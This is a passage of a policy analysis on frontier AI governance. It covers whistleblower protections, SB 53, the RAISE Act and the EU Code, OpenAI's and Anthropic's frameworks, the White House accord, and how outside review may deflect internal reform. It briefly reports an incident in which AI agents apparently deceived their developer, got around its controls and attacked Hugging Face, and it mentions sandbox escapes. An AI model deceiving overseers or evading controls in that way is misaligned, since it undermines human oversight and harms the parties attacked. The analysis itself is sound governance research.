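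The Institute also scored 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10, with 0 where it found no information. Several of them bear directly on outside review:

| Feature of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Protects reports that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
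| States that non-disclosure agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Has a separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Acknowledges a report within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitors for retaliation for a year after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI scores well on procedure. It promises a whistleblower an acknowledgement within seven days and an update within 30, and gives employees a separate way to report a senior executive. It scores poorly on the features that matter most to an outside evaluator. OpenAI told the Institute that it fully protects external disclosures, but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws. METR is not a government agency, so an employee who told METR about a weak safeguard could not be sure that the policy applied.

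OpenAI's survey answer also does not list misleading statements to outsiders, including evaluators, among the concerns its policy explicitly covers. Both of the other companies that answered include them. An OpenAI engineer who learns that a manager has given Apollo an incomplete account of a training run could perhaps report it as a general safety concern, but would have to hope that the investigators read the policy that way. OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence to the policy.

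A good written policy does not guarantee that staff will use it. No company in the index scored above 0 for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works, or for having an independent body certify it. An internal audit unit could do much of this measurement without access to model weights. It could count the reports, check how long the company took to answer them, and find out how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

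## What the law requires of developers and reviewers

Developers wrote the whistleblowing policies in that index, but California law now limits their discretion. A law on AI safety can require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, admit outside reviewers, protect staff who raise concerns, or change who makes decisions. So far, American states have concentrated on the first two. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

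### Publishing a framework and following it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about certain serious incidents within 15 days.

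The law lists subjects for the framework, including risk thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and the use of outside assessors, but the company decides what to promise on each. This makes the law fairly easy to enforce, because the attorney general can compare a company's conduct with its framework. It also lets a company limit its obligations under the framework by promising little.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, treats frameworks and model reports as already required by law in both states. It proposes also requiring developers to report regularly on their overall risk and to use independent evaluators regularly.

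The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow a duty to report incidents can be. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the attack caused none of these. OpenAI would have had to report it only if three conditions were met, each open to legal dispute: the agents deceived the company to get around its controls, they did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

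Lehane wants a clearer rule requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing if their model gets past its security without permission and gains material access to its protected systems. This would help victims who have not noticed an attack. Hugging Face had already noticed, so it would have learned only who was responsible.

### Admitting an outside reviewer

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of roughly one major model every 110 days. At that pace, a developer could release three more models before the first audit year begins.

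California's legislature passed two measures in 2026 that deal with reviewers. Lehane describes SB 813 as a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 as a set of registration, independence, transparency and accountability requirements for AI auditors. Both could make it harder for unqualified reviewers or those with conflicts of interest to enter the market, but as Lehane describes them, neither requires developers to hire a reviewer. OpenAI endorsed both in September but would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, so that a single national standard governs reviewers' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

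The European Union has the most detailed rules on outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but must then show the European Commission that they comply by other means.

Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second applies if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator and makes the initial judgement that a model is "similarly safe". The second exception could matter a good deal because the field has only a few dozen evaluation organisations.

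### Protecting staff

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This last duty is useful because it gives the board information that managers have less opportunity to filter.

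The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or particular people inside the company, not to an outside evaluator. The law therefore leaves the same gap as OpenAI's own policy for staff who talk to METR.

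### Changing who decides

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies who inside a company must approve a release. The Code of Practice comes closer by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk to a board-level body and to name the managers responsible for managing it. Signatories must also arrange for someone, such as an internal auditor, to assure the board that the process works. This structure is close to the one Gomez and colleagues recommend.

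OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies these rules by assigning oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. That board could perhaps keep a model off the European market, but it seems very unlikely to stop a training run in California. The framework does not explain what the board can stop, and it names no internal auditor.

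The terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won from OpenAI in 2025 do much more to change who makes decisions, but they came from a negotiation over its restructuring and bind only OpenAI. General law may also provide stronger remedies than AI law. The unfair competition and public nuisance laws behind California's suit against OpenAI allow a court to order changes in how a company operates, while the remedy for violating a framework under SB 53 is a fine.

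| Law | Main duties | Start date | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on models and serious incidents; protect safety staff | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
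| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risk; under the Code, use outside evaluators and assign oversight to a board | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, while the fine for one violation in California is at most $1 million. A company of that size would fear the publicity and the investigation in California much more than the fine.

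### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less in their safety frameworks, because it penalises them for breaking those promises. Before the law, a developer that ignored its own framework risked its reputation. Now its lawyers have to consider whether each sentence could lead to a penalty, which gives them a reason to prefer "we may" to "we will".

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework voluntarily and last revised it in April 2025. On 28 May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary the EU Code requires. So the newer document is the one California can penalise OpenAI for not following. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one and lists four differences. The table compares the two documents' wording on each.

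| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the Critical level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt to development; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI will work with them if it decides a deployment warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
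| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses threats, thresholds and safeguards, and makes recommendations | Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |

OpenAI's older promise and newer wording on outside evaluators differ less than Not For Private Gain suggests. OpenAI decides when the older promise applies, even though it sounds firm. The newer wording is still awkward for OpenAI, because the Code it is meant to satisfy requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies. OpenAI may have made a firmer commitment in the full version it gives to European regulators.

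The advisory group's role has also changed less than the list implies. It could only make recommendations under the older framework too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The newer framework refers readers to the older one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

The other two differences are serious. How the legally binding document treats internal models determines whether it applies to a case like the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from an unreleased research model. It might apply, because the agents did get around oversight, but OpenAI could use the phrase "in some cases" to argue that it does not.

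The missing halt matters because OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, in September. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. According to eWeek, the company was preparing another version in August, but none appears to have come out. Read strictly, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had written the missing standard. OpenAI could reply that it had paused some work and built safeguards that served the same purpose. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards "at the moment of need".

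This dispute barely arises under the newer framework, which required OpenAI to judge the remaining risk acceptable before deployment, as it did. The company has a legal duty to follow that framework, but no equivalent duty to follow its Preparedness Framework, which it may have broken. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which gives the Preparedness Framework some legal weight, but proving that a statement was misleading is harder than showing that a developer broke a rule.

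OpenAI (2026) presented the change differently, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. A company also has ordinary reasons to keep two documents. California and the EU define risks in their own ways, and a company might not want to rewrite its internal policy whenever a legislature changes a definition.

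The newer framework is also stronger in some respects. It covers smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, whereas the older one refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It includes risk levels for loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. The company must document why it accepts a model's risks and what could make that justification fail, which is a small step towards a safety case. It must also publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, after presenting them to the SSC and the Irish board.

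The law required OpenAI to cover more subjects and produce more paperwork, but the company's firmest promise stayed in the voluntary document. It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Critics had claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February broke California's AI safety law. That claim would have given the company a reason to define its obligations more narrowly when it wrote the new framework three months later, but there is no direct evidence that this was its motive. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting more of the content themselves, as Illinois does by requiring an audit whether or not a company has promised one.

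### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, and Brockman, in place of Altman, for OpenAI. The other two were Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

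The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text, in which each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
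3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This is a sensible design. The second layer resembles internal audit, and the fourth gives an outside reviewer someone in authority to report to. If the six companies implemented all of it properly, their internal governance reforms would go further than any American statute requires.

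The accord has no legal force, so nobody can make the companies comply, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree the scope of its audit. A company that openly dropped one of the four layers would break its promise but not the law, though it might face a claim that it had deceived its customers if it falsely said it had all four.

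The board committee must oversee the controls and make sure the company fixes problems, but the text doesn't explicitly give it the power to stop a training run or a release. Its independence would also be limited at Meta and xAI, where a controlling founder can replace the directors.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework a positive step in many ways but noted that other questions remained unanswered. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The next section discusses whether such voluntary steps make legislation less likely.

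### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, predates the accord. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. He had released a discussion draft of the wider package in June, so the bill was not simply a reaction to the incident.

A proposed bipartisan bill's duties would increase with the size of the developer and would include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development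 if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties.

That would give someone outside the company the right to make a decision, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not do. But the threshold is high. In May, OpenAI's own staff did not realise the agents' message board was important, so they could hardly have told a government official that it showed an imminent catastrophe. The audits would probably do more to catch problems at that stage, if the auditors looked at internal testing as well as finished models.

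*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress then weakened the federal audits or failed to fund the people who license auditors, Illinois might not be able to fill the gap.

In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, though they may still face opposition from Trump (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published her own framework in October. She wants independent audits before release and would require developers to give qualified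 testers the access they need (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Such a right would address testers' dependence on developers for access, which most of the funding proposals leave in place.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block unsafe ones. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators with employee-like access, which Anthropic has so far offered voluntarily.

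The fourth principle would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a more capable model before using it to help build its successors. The fifth would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels unless their safeguards had improved to match. Together these rules would take away much of developers' discretion over timing, and they would apply even to models that are never released to the public.

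Anthropic has begun to act on some of this. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and plans to try a 14-day waiting period. The law Amodei wants would impose a wait more than four times as long. This looks inconsistent, but it is also the best argument for legislation, because a company that waits 90 days by itself may lose its lead and would lose much less if its rivals had to wait too.

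Amodei would let states pass stricter rules than the federal minimum, though in June Anthropic appeared more willing to let federal law displace state rules on the specific safety functions it covered. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the new rules, so a company could not use a clean external audit as a complete defence in court.

None of the five principles covers boards, internal audit or staff. Amodei would constrain the company from outside and leave its internal distribution of power unchanged. That may be reasonable, since a government veto works regardless of who sits on the board, but the approach would depend heavily on evaluators and officials learning what employees know.

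Trump had argued in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day Amodei published his proposals. Investors may have liked the rules or expected that Congress would never pass them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics wanted more than Amodei had proposed. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, answered that "laws are better" than blog posts (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

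OpenAI's call for shared standards followed within hours. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, so society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Like Amodei, they wanted common rules so that careful companies would not fall behind, according to InfoCom. Amodei would let a government or licensed tester block a model, but Altman and Brockman did not settle who would enforce their limits.

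OpenAI had been more specific earlier in the year, in a blueprint for federal law that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, found that the Center could not block deployment. If the Center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If it were understaffed, it would miss deadlines regularly, and companies would go on deciding for themselves when a model was safe enough. The Institute suggested that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

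## How outside cooperation can reduce pressure for internal change

Whether Congress passes any of these bills depends partly on how much voters and legislators want one. A developer with evaluators already in its offices can argue that a law, or a change in who holds power inside the company, is less necessary. Deflection occurs when this argument succeeds even though the evaluators do not do what the reform would have done.

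Cooperation could lower the pressure for internal change by reassuring the public that someone competent is watching, or by persuading legislators to postpone a law. It could also take up critics' time and win some of their loyalty, since people rarely attack an organisation they hope to work with. Finally, it could help a company decouple, which means adopting rules for outsiders to see while its staff carry on as before. Researchers have measured something close to decoupling in the chemical industry and have run experiments on reassurance and on pre-empting legislation, but the evidence about critics' time is mostly anecdotal.

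### Rules for outsiders to see

The idea of decoupling goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society expects them, not because they help with the work. An organisation that meets these expectations gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. But the expected structures can get in the way of daily work, so the organisation keeps them separate from it. It also avoids close inspection, which would reveal the gap between its formal structures and its actual work.

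That last point counts in favour of developers that give outsiders access. A company whose safety framework existed only for show would be foolish to let six METR employees into its internal systems, so Anthropic's scheme is some evidence against decoupling at Anthropic. The evidence is weaker where a contract keeps reviewers away from places where they could see a gap between the framework and practice. OpenAI's limits on what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff have this effect, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

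Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, worried in *The Audit Society* (1997) that inspections could themselves become partly for show. Auditors often cannot check what people care about, such as whether a hospital treats its patients well, so they check the hospital's quality-control system. The hospital then puts its effort into having a system that auditors can check. The audit reassures the public, who may learn very little about the care. A reviewer who confirms that an AI company has a monitoring tool, an alert procedure and an on-call team has done this kind of audit. OpenAI could probably have passed one in June, shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

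### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

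The codes specified what companies had to manage but not how much pollution they had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or, in theory, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, but the programme did not require outside verification. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

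American factories above a certain size have to report their toxic emissions to the federal government, so the researchers had figures for 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

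Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 points a year. This gap is statistically significant but fairly small, since the yearly change in a company's score had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap was not significant in a stricter test that compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so that test had little data to draw on. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim that membership made companies worse, though they are more confident that it brought no improvement.

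After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50%, but the programme's members were not responsible for the acceleration.

One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme turned outsiders' attention towards companies that had not joined. If so, a company could deflect pressure by signing up. Membership also worked as informal insurance, because a company that had an accident could point to the codes as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Both benefits depended on outsiders being unable to tell good members from bad ones.

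A shared reputation further reduces the pressure for internal change. Fishermen who overfish eventually run out of fish, so they have a direct reason to enforce limits on one another. When a chemical company pollutes, it mainly damages the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect by improving public opinion without improving the plants. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself, so each company has some reason to leave the effort to others.

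Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier in the study than they were. The emissions data also don't cover whether members had fewer accidents or helped their suppliers improve. The most important limit for AI is that Responsible Care did not require outside checks in those years, so the study is good evidence about unverified promises but much weaker evidence about a reviewer like METR that can look at internal records.

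King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where self-regulation appears to have worked better. The nuclear industry's own institute twice passed its assessment of a plant operator to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Embedded evaluators could well become informed, but the only sanction they can impose themselves is publicity.

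### When a voluntary step replaces a law

People who want a law passed have to organise, lobby and follow the details for years. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can take advantage of this by improving their conduct just enough that a law is no longer worth the trouble.

Suppose a law would be worth 12 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 5, for a net gain of 7. If companies voluntarily do something worth 8, the law would add only 4, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so people have no reason to campaign. The public ends up with 8, slightly more than the 7 it would have gained from the law, so this kind of pre-emption is a reasonable bargain for the public.

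Accepting a voluntary step instead of campaigning becomes a bad trade when people overestimate what the step is worth. If it appears to be worth 8 but is worth only 3, people still stay at home and end up 4 worse off than if they had campaigned. An honest outside reviewer can prevent this mistake by telling people what the step is worth, but a reviewer who lends a company credibility without being able to check much can cause it. Companies can also withdraw a voluntary step once the campaign has broken up, whereas a law stays in force until legislators repeal it.

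Maxwell and colleagues used growing membership of conservation groups as a proxy for a greater threat of regulation, and found that companies responded by reducing their toxic releases. This supports the first half of the theory, that pressure produces voluntary action, but it does not show that such action then prevents a law.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to measure how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The result for activists is striking because they are presumably more sceptical of company announcements than most people. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

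The White House accord comes close to that condition, since it covers most of the leading American developers. Six companies can claim to be solving the problem together, which is more persuasive than one company claiming it while its rivals do nothing. However, the experiment recorded people's answers rather than their votes, and it concerned the environment, a much more familiar issue than AI. California sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after the accord, and the Democrats who will soon control Congress still want mandatory audits. The accord has not ended the demand for legislation so far, though nobody can tell how much stronger that demand would have been without it.

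A company's announcement that it is changing its practices can also increase support for legislation by reminding people that there is a problem. Some experiments have found such an increase, depending on people's politics. The effect of voluntary action on public opinion therefore probably varies, and a new contract with an evaluator won't necessarily make a law less likely.

The effect of self-regulation also depends on whether a regulator is already active. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a theoretical model in which a company that faces no regulator regulates itself to avoid or end a boycott. The possibility of self-regulation then benefits activists and hurts the company. When there is a regulator, the company gains and activists lose, because the company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules. Egorov and Harstad find that the possibility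 of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. AI developers release several major models a year, so even a short delay means more models are released under whatever voluntary arrangements exist at the time.

### The time and loyalty of critics

Responsible Care also had a Public Advisory Panel. The industry abolished it in 2000, and its successor, the "Leadership Dialog", lasted until 2006, according to the personal website *Environmental Ethics*, which cites this as a sign of the industry's tepid commitment. The outsiders who had put time into these bodies evidently could not keep them open. Self-regulation can still do part of a regulator's job, according to the site.

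There are few AI evaluators, and one who spends a month negotiating for another set of logs has less time to work on the question of who can stop a training run. Mikita Balesni's complaint about evaluators bargaining with OpenAI suggests that such negotiations do take time from other work. METR's reluctance to contest redactions suggests that evaluators who are given access develop some loyalty to the developer.

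It is hard to show that cooperation has made outside evaluators quieter overall. METR's president could tell the Senate more about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had let METR investigate it. Apollo and METR have also used their positions to ask publicly for broader access. Critics who refuse all contact with developers remain completely free to speak but often have less to report. Pressure for internal change would suffer more if critics who care mainly about boards and votes gave up that work to become evaluators, but there is little evidence that this has happened.

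### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an internal reform, such as giving a board committee its own staff and a veto over training runs, would cost a company 10 units, and outside pressure makes the reform 60% likely. The company's expected cost is then 6. If the company can spend 2 on cooperation with outsiders, and this reassures people enough to cut the probability of reform to 20%, its expected cost falls to 4, with 2 for the cooperation and 2 for the reform.

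The reform, if it happened, would prevent 50 units of harm. Without cooperation, it prevents 30 units on average (0.6 × 50), and with cooperation only 10 (0.2 × 50). The cooperation must therefore itself prevent more than 20 units of harm for the public to gain. If it prevents 25, perhaps because the evaluators catch a dangerous model that the committee would have missed, substitution has worked and people have no reason to complain that the reform became less likely. If it prevents 5, the public is worse off by 15, even though the company can truthfully say that its outside reviewers are doing useful work.

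Review might instead make reform more likely by exposing faults that people then want fixed. If the probability of reform rises to 0.7, the company expects to pay 9.

| Situation | Probability of reform | Company's expected cost | Harm the reform prevents on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0.6 | 6 | 30 |
| Cooperation that reassures | 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Cooperation at the company's break-even point | 0.4 | 6 | 20 |
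| Cooperation that exposes faults | 0.7 | 9 | 35 |

A company that considers only the cost of reform will not volunteer unless it expects the probability to end up below 0.4. The public then loses more than 10 units of protection from the reform, which the cooperation has to make up for. A company that foresees the outcome in the last row has less reason to volunteer, even though the public should want that kind of review most.

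Taken literally, the model is too cynical, because it implies that companies volunteer only for deflection and leaves out other things they gain from review. An evaluator may find a flaw before it leads to a lawsuit, and a good reputation for safety makes it easier to hire researchers who care about it. If these benefits are worth more than 3 units, the company will volunteer even for review that makes reform more likely. Executives may also want to find out whether their models are dangerous.

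The more realistic worry is that a company volunteers for review in good faith and then negotiates the terms. It loses little by insisting on a narrow scope and a list of approved staff, but these limits could turn a review that exposes faults into one that mostly reassures. If the law required companies to accept reviewers, a company that feared the results could not refuse, but it would still have the same reason to keep the review shallow.

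How much deflection matters also depends on how well the reform would have worked. If the reform would prevent 20 units of harm instead of 50, cooperation needs to prevent only a little over 8 to leave the public better off. Someone who thinks boards will always put profit first should therefore worry less about losing board reform and more about whether the outside reviewers are any good.

### How review can increase the pressure

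Responsible Care did eventually change. In 2002 the industry answered the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A later article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing called the programme's evolution towards mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable", even if the programme had started as a way to head off regulation.

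King believes that his study with Lenox contributed to the adoption of third-party verification. According to a federal government report he cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, their research had a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King is describing the influence of his own work, and requiring verification does not by itself make plants cleaner. Still, the industry adopted a check it had lacked after outsiders published evidence that members were not improving faster than other firms.

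King and Lenox studied the chemical industry without its invitation, using emissions data that the law required factories to report. They therefore needed no contract and could not lose access by publishing an unwelcome result. AI has no comparable public record of things like how often agents escape their sandboxes or how long staff take to respond, so outsiders who want those figures usually have to ask the developer.

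Invited reviewers can create pressure in other ways. An employee who wants to delay a model has a stronger case with an outside report, because colleagues cannot dismiss the concern as one person's anxiety. OpenAI's SSC will receive Transluce's findings unredacted, which could help a director who already has doubts about the company's evaluations. METR's questions also led Anthropic to discover a problem with its account of training pressure, and managers find it harder to ignore a problem they have described publicly.

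Competition can spread a practice from one developer to another. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators, and the narrower access in OpenAI's contracts then became embarrassing mainly because a rival had offered more. Something similar may have happened in the chemical industry, where King and Lenox had thought Responsible Care might raise the standard for companies outside it. Non-members improved faster than members, which fits that explanation as well as it fits deflection. But the Duke Chronicle reports that Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, so the programme may not explain much of it either way.

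### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of both mechanisms because one revision loosened a promise about internal decisions and added outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and it included a commitment to pause.

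Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and it separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap. It also has rules on external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, covering how the company selects reviewers, what access they get and when, and what their reviews should contain.

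Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from using it for more than two years. It wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. An Anthropic employee gave a franker personal account in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But the employee accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

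The competitive argument is serious. If a careful developer stops while less careful rivals continue, it loses influence and the world may be no safer. However, competition from rivals that had made no such promise was always the most likely test of the pledge, and a company can see that difficulty as easily when it makes the promise as it can two years later.

Critics objected both to the change and to how Anthropic had described the old policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still gave the company credit for honesty in breaking a commitment openly rather than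 quietly just before a release.

If the new outside review deflected pressure for internal change, it should have helped Anthropic drop a burdensome promise. The timing fits, and the announcement emphasised accountability. But the people who followed the policy most closely were not reassured. Anthropic would also probably have loosened the pledge without any external review, because its rivals were not bound by one. The wider public may have been easier to reassure, but there is no good evidence on that.

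External review does not replace the commitment Anthropic gave up, because a reviewer can report that safeguards are inadequate, while the old policy also specified what the company had to do about it. The old pledge was still weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could rewrite it. A promise that a company can rewrite may help it resist small temptations, but offers much less protection when keeping the promise would require a large sacrifice.

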